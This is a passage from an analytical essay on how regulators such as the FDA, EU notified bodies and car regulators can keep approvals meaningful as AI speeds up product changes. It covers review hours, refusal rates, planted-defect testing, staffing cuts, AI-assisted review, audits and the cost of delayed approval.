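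But a good average doesn't excuse a risk the company could have avoided. Waymo had known since May that its cars might enter closed freeway lanes. Real closures vary so much that a test track might not have exposed the problems that remained after the fix. Specialists behind the wheel could have encountered the same closures on the same roads and braked when the software didn't. Waymo has tested on freeways this way since the November ban.

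## When approval becomes a formality

California could bar Waymo from freeways because officials reviewed what had happened and were willing to refuse. Approval becomes a formality when reviewers would approve a change whether or not it was safe. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a certifier who approves 97 percent of changes may be careless or may have careful applicants. Better measures are the hours of review behind each decision, the share of changes refused or sent back, the share of planted defects that reviewers catch, and how often an independent second review reaches a different answer.

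### Hours and refusals

Certifiers rarely publish how many hours they spend on reviews, but the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives the average for each type of submission, based on time sheets.

| Submission | Hours per review, fiscal 2024 | Hours per review, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | 1,967 | 2,077 |
| De Novo | 592 | 717 |
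| 180-day supplement | 246 | 174 |
| 510(k) | 106 | 104 |
| Real-time supplement | 30 | 28 |

The average time FDA spent on 180-day supplements, the route for significant changes to high-risk devices, fell by 29 percent in a year when the agency lost many staff. FDA expects these averages to vary from year to year with the number and complexity of submissions, so the supplements may have been easier. Reviewers may also have worked more efficiently or less thoroughly. The hours alone don't show which explanation is right.

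According to the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2025), the agency's device centre accepted for review 3,461 of the 510(k)s it received in fiscal 2024 and cleared 83 percent of those. Another 16 percent were refused, withdrawn, or deleted after the company stopped responding. Companies withdrew 228 submissions and the FDA formally refused 139, so the refusal rate alone makes the review look less strict than it was. At least 60 percent of the submissions that reached a decision had first gone back to the manufacturer.

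Refusal rates differ a lot between offices within the agency. The office for surgical and infection-control devices refused 1.4 percent of the 510(k)s it decided, and the cardiovascular office refused 8.2 percent. Cardiovascular reviewers may be stricter, or heart devices may be harder to get right. Paperwork also affects whether a submission is refused. The share of 510(k)s that the centre rejected before review fell from 20.5 percent in fiscal 2023 to 5.4 percent in 2024, probably because it began requiring an electronic form that flags missing sections.

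A refusal rate depends on both how many submissions are bad and how many of the bad ones reviewers catch. If reviewers never refuse a good device, a refusal rate of 4.6 percent could mean that 5 percent of submissions are bad and reviewers catch 92 percent of those, or that 46 percent are bad and reviewers catch 10 percent of those.

### Planted defects and second opinions

A certifier can estimate how many bad submissions its reviewers approve by planting files with known faults in the normal workload. Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted files. The estimated catch rate is 80 percent, though with so few files the true rate could be anywhere from about 61 to 92 percent. At 80 percent, a refusal rate of 4.6 percent implies that about 5.8 percent of submissions are bad and that 1.2 percent are bad but pass. On 3,010 decisions a year, that would be about 35 devices. The estimate assumes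 that planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange.

None of the three industries' certifiers appears to publish a catch rate, but outsiders have occasionally measured something similar. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, submitted 20 fake products to the Energy Star efficiency scheme and obtained certification for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. Dutch journalists later sent notified bodies a file for a pelvic implant based on the netting from a bag of mandarins, and reported that three of them saw no major objection. These were stunts, and they don't establish a catch rate for device review. Airport security shows that testing reviewers with fakes works as a routine, because the software in many X-ray machines inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags and records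 whether the screener reacts.

Another way to check approval decisions is to have a second team review the same change without knowing the first result. When the AI conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees in 2014, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. If two teams of device reviewers disagreed that often about changes near the threshold, manufacturers would have reason to doubt refusals, and patients to doubt approvals. Agreement would be less informative, because two teams with the same training can make the same mistake.

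Car regulators come closest to publishing independent re-tests, because they buy finished cars. EU countries must test at least one car for every 40,000 registered the year before, and the US safety agency posts its compliance test reports. These tests check the finished product, which is arguably more useful than checking the paperwork, but they cover few versions of any product.

A manufacturer can pay an accredited outside organisation to review some types of 510(k) submission before the FDA makes the final decision. Under the draft of its next agreement with industry, *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, the FDA would aim to stop routinely re-reviewing this work and rely on audits of the outside reviewers instead. This would reduce duplicated work but remove a regular comparison between two sets of reviewers. The draft also includes a pilot in which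 a company submits one device to the FDA and at least two foreign regulators at once. By September 2030, the FDA would publish how far the regulators' questions matched and how their approaches differed.

### Reviewers after the 2025 cuts

American device companies pay fees for reviews, and in return the FDA promises to meet deadlines. Congress renews the arrangement, known as MDUFA, every five years. The current version runs to September 2027, and MDUFA VI would follow it.

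The FDA suddenly fired medical device staff in February 2025. BioPharma Dive quoted an industry representative who had heard that the firings affected 230 to 240 people in the device centre, though the government did not confirm a number. One consultant learned on the morning of a meeting about a client's 510(k) that the three experts due to attend had lost their jobs over the weekend. The agency soon asked some of the fired staff to return, but more layoffs followed in April, along with retirements and resignations.

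The effect of the staff cuts on paid review time looks small so far. FDA reports that the office that evaluates devices used the equivalent of 1,197 full-time staff on fee-related work in fiscal 2024 and 1,176 in fiscal 2025. But fiscal 2025 included several months before the cuts, and an average doesn't show whether the people who left were the only ones who understood a subject such as battery safety. Former employees told MedTech Dive in 2026 that those who stayed had large workloads and little support. An FDA official, quoted by RAPS, said "We're running out of bandwidth to get all of our work done."

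Recruitment has since picked up. Device officials said in October 2026 that they were focused on restaffing (RAPS, *Tarver*), but the agency as a whole still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026).

The FDA kept meeting its deadlines through all this. The centre's director said in October 2025 that it was on track for its goals (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Tarver*), and the agency counts 46 of 48 goals for fiscal 2023 to 2025 as met or on track. The FDA promises to decide 510(k)s within 90 days of FDA time, and at least 40 percent of the fiscal 2024 decisions came between day 85 and day 90. Some crowding is natural when people plan their work around a due date. The National Center for Health Research, an advocacy group, makes a more worrying claim in its *NCHR Comment on the Reauthorization of MDUFA*. Former reviewers told the group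 that staff too often meet deadlines by reviewing sections outside their expertise, skipping sections or guessing. The group doesn't say how many reviewers it spoke to, so its claim doesn't show how common these practices are. Planting defects in submissions would test the claim directly.

Work without a fee-linked deadline seems to have suffered more visibly. MedTech Dive found that the device centre posted two early alerts and one recall notice in April 2025, compared with about seven recall notices a month over the previous two years. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) lists insufficient staffing among the problems in the FDA's oversight of recalls, which covered nearly 4,000 devices from 2020 to 2024. Recall oversight needs enough staff if certifiers mean to approve changes faster and rely on monitoring to catch mistakes.

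MDUFA VI would keep most deadlines as they are. The goal for the average 510(k), counting the manufacturer's time as well as the agency's, would start at 128 days in fiscal 2028 and fall to 112 in 2032. The average for fiscal 2024 submissions was about 143 days. MDUFA VI would drop hiring targets, and the FDA would instead report the number of staff in each office twice a year. From fiscal 2030, the agency would also tell industry the estimated effort behind each type of submission.

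Most of the agreement's numerical targets concern speed. One of the few about quality requires reviewers to explain the basis for 95 percent of their requests for more information, and auditors will sample the letters to check. Manufacturers deserve that, but the draft sets no target for checking a similar sample of clearances to see whether a reviewer should have objected, though this check would cost little more.

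Hiring alone couldn't match a large increase in changes. The FDA received 4,151 510(k)s in fiscal 2025, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. At 104 hours each and 2,088 paid hours per person per year, reviewing them took the equivalent of about 207 full-time people. Ten times as many submissions would require about 1,860 more employees, which is more than the whole evaluation office has. At the average payroll cost of $222,344, the added staff would cost $414 million a year, nearly as much as the $420 million the FDA collected in total device fees. If the agency kept the same 207 people, each submission would get a little over ten hours.

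Elsewhere the information is patchier. MedTech Europe, the European industry association, found in 2022 that certification by a notified body took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as under the old law. More notified bodies have opened since, so the wait may be shorter now. The FAA doesn't publish a clean annual count of aircraft certification applications or an average delay, according to *TC process merits faster processing*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions. The post reprints an article that attributes delays partly to the agency's dependence on spreadsheets and paper files, and partly to disputes and engineering problems at the applicants.

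### AI on the reviewer's side

If AI increases the number of design changes, it may also help regulators review them. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a large language model assistant, to summarise reports, compare labels and speed up reviews. Employees told CNN in July that it had cited nonexistent studies, and the agency's leaders replied that using it was optional. RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* reports that the agency announced a deputy commissioner for technology and AI in September 2026. The FDA does not appear to have published any comparison of what reviewers catch with and without these tools.

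Outside researchers have tested AI on a task close to the reading part of the job. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 extract facts from the FDA's public summaries of 1,227 AI devices. It matched human annotators on the number of hospitals in a validation study 82 percent of the time, while human annotators agreed with one another 91 percent of the time on a similar task. An error rate of nearly one in five is far too high for accepting a test result, though it is tolerable for spotting trends.

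The same model also classified 1,841 reports of problems with these devices without seeing the manufacturers' classifications. Its event type differed from theirs in 119 reports. In one, a stroke patient vomited and died during an MRI scan, and the camera's position kept staff from seeing the patient's distress. The manufacturer had filed the report as an injury. The model classified it as a death, and all four human reviewers agreed. No agency has enough people to reread every report this way, and a model that only flags reports for a person to review does limited harm when it is wrong.

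Approving is riskier than flagging, because people tend to go along with a machine's suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists rated about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 percent right and the most experienced 46 percent. The effect may be weaker for device reviewers, who have weeks rather than minutes. But that difference shrinks when a reviewer has ten hours for a file that used to take a hundred.

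People do better when the AI looks for faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), a study from OpenAI, compared AI critics with paid human reviewers on code with inserted bugs. The AI caught more of the bugs but also reported problems that weren't there. People working with the AI caught about as many bugs as the AI alone and raised fewer false alarms. For certification, this suggests asking the AI for objections and leaving the approval to a person who has to answer them.

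Applicants can also use AI. Companies can already buy software that drafts submissions, links each requirement to a test report and fills in missing explanations. It should reduce clerical errors, but it also removes a clue that reviewers have long relied on, since a muddled file often meant a muddled design process and now every file can be well written.

The designer and the reviewer may be using the same few AI models. Suppose an AI design tool overlooks 10 percent of hazards, and a reviewer whose errors are unrelated also overlooks 10 percent. Together they miss 1 in 100. If the reviewer's model instead overlooks half of the hazards that the designer's model overlooked, they miss 5 in 100, even though the reviewer still overlooks only 10 percent overall. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that on one set of questions, two models that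 were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. That is well above chance, and it held across models from different companies.

Evidence that a model favours its own work is more mixed in the device study. When GPT-4.1 and a manufacturer disagreed about the type of event, GPT-4.1 acting as judge chose its own earlier answer 86 percent of the time, excluding ties. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from another company, chose GPT-4.1's answer only 67 percent of the time, but human judges did so 88 percent of the time, on a much smaller sample. When the question was which part of the device had failed, Claude favoured GPT-4.1's answers slightly more often than GPT-4.1 did. A certifier can't assume that using a model from another supplier will or won't help, but it could test this by planting faults that the applicant's kind of model is known to miss.

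### Limiting the flow of changes

Certifiers can also require companies to submit changes in batches. This spreads the fixed work of a review over several changes, but it makes refusal harder. If each change has a 2 percent chance of being defective, a batch of ten contains at least one defect 18 percent of the time. Refusing the batch then delays nine changes that are probably fine, some of which may be safety fixes, so the reviewer is under pressure to approve it. Companies can reduce this pressure by keeping the changes separable, so that they can remove one without retesting the others.

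According to the Federal Register (2025), US law sets each device fee as a percentage of the fee for premarket approval. A standard 510(k) cost $26,067 in fiscal 2026, while the 104 hours of review cost about $11,000 in payroll, so extra submissions can pay for extra reviewers if the agency is allowed to hire them. In fiscal 2025 the FDA narrowly missed its fee-funded hiring goal because of a government-wide freeze. The fee also gives manufacturers a reason to document a change in a letter to file, which is free, instead of submitting it for review. Charging a small amount for every recorded change, reviewed or not, would weaken that incentive and give the agency a count of changes that it now lacks.

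Expiry dates force somebody to review the whole product again, which can catch drift that reviews of single changes miss. EU medical device certificates last at most five years. But an expiry date becomes a formality when too many certificates expire together for anyone to enforce it. After the EU replaced its device law, about 23,000 old certificates were due to lapse by May 2024. By October 2022 notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 under the new law, and legislators postponed the deadline to avoid shortages. In December 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit with periodic reviews based on risk.

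China has tried restricting updates directly. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file wireless software updates with the government before sending them out. Updates that add automated driving functions need approval, and companies must treat updates that fix safety defects as recalls. In April, officials met representatives of about 60 companies and told them not to use customers as testers. According to accounts of the meeting, officials also wanted fewer updates.

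Limiting how often companies can release updates keeps each version on the road longer, which gives more time to measure how safe it is. But in the earlier example of a fleet with ten dangerous failures a year, a doubled failure rate would be detected only 38 percent of the time even with quarterly releases, so an effective limit would have to allow releases even less often. It would also delay good updates. Security patches would need an exemption, which would give companies a reason to describe other changes as security patches. Limits seem best suited to changes that nobody needs urgently, such as a new steering feel.

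### Random audits and penalties

A certifier that can't review every change can review a random few in depth. Suppose a company makes 20 bad changes in a year and the certifier audits 5 percent of all its changes. The chance of catching at least one bad change is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Even so, each bad change has a 95 percent chance of passing, and on average 19 of the 20 reach customers. If audits find only 60 percent of the faults in the files they examine, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.97^20, or 46 percent.

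Audits at this rate therefore protect the public mainly by changing what companies do beforehand. Suppose that skipping proper validation saves $50,000 per change. A company that thinks only about money will skip it unless the expected penalty is larger:

penalty × chance of audit × chance that the audit finds the fault > $50,000

With a 5 percent audit rate and a 60 percent chance of finding the fault, the penalty has to exceed $1.67 million per bad change to deter a manufacturer. US law caps most civil penalties for device violations at $15,000 each and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. Most of the deterrence comes from recalls, lawsuits and lost sales. For cars, the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle, so the total fine can soon exceed any saving on tests.

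A better penalty may be a wider audit, in which one bad change leads the certifier to re-examine every change the company made that year. A company with 20 bad changes would then have a 64 percent chance of having all 20 found, assuming the audits miss nothing. The expected number found would rise from 1 to about 13, and most of the extra work would fall on companies that have already failed a check. The company could also lose the right to sort its own changes until its error rate improves, which is a heavier penalty for companies that make more changes.

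Penalties do little about mistakes a company doesn't know it is making, except make it spend more to find them. They can also lead engineers to hide problems. Aviation regulators have long been more lenient with companies that report their own violations, and a certifier could do the same with a company that finds a bad change before the auditor does.

A deep audit takes 104 hours, so auditing 5 percent of 1,000 changes a month would occupy about 30 full-time reviewers for a single company. Auditing fewer changes would be reasonable if the certifier picked them after the files were closed, so that nobody could give those files special preparation, and picked more of them from parts whose failure would kill someone.

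### What delay costs

All of these remedies slow some good changes, and patients can die waiting for a better device. Some people with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the heart's main valve, are too ill for open-heart surgery but can have a replacement valve threaded in through an artery. Europe allowed the first of these valves onto the market in 2007. The FDA approved one in November 2011, more than a year after the results of a trial of 358 inoperable patients were published. After a year, 50.7 percent of those on standard treatment had died, compared with 30.7 percent of those who received the valve. At those rates, for every 100 such Americans who went without the valve, about 20 more died within a year than would have died with it.

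But Europe had approved the valve without that trial. Doctors learned how many lives it saved because the FDA required the trial, which also found more strokes among patients who got the valve. Faster American approval in 2007 would have saved lives, though nobody could have known that with confidence then. Across many devices, early approval has been linked to more safety problems. Hwang and colleagues (2016) studied 309 devices, about two thirds of which had approval in both the EU and the US, and found safety alerts or recalls for 27 percent of those approved first in the EU and 14 percent of those approved first in the US. The devices differ in other ways too, and some of the gap may come from longer use of those approved first in the EU.

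The case for speed is strongest for the year's most valuable changes. Suppose an update to a heart monitor would prevent 12 deaths a year, and review takes 134 days, the median for an AI device on the 510(k) route. The delay would lead to about 4.4 deaths. If 5 percent of such updates contained a fault that would kill 100 people, and review caught 80 percent of those faults, review would save an average of 4 lives per update. Review would then do slightly more harm than good, but a one-month review that caught the same faults would be clearly worthwhile.

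For an update that would prevent one death every ten years, the same delay leads to about 0.04 deaths. AI tools that propose hundreds of changes will probably produce many like this and a few like the first. A certifier that handles files in order of arrival delays the valuable changes while it reviews trivial ones, so it should ask applicants how much harm each month of delay would cause and check the answers in its audits.
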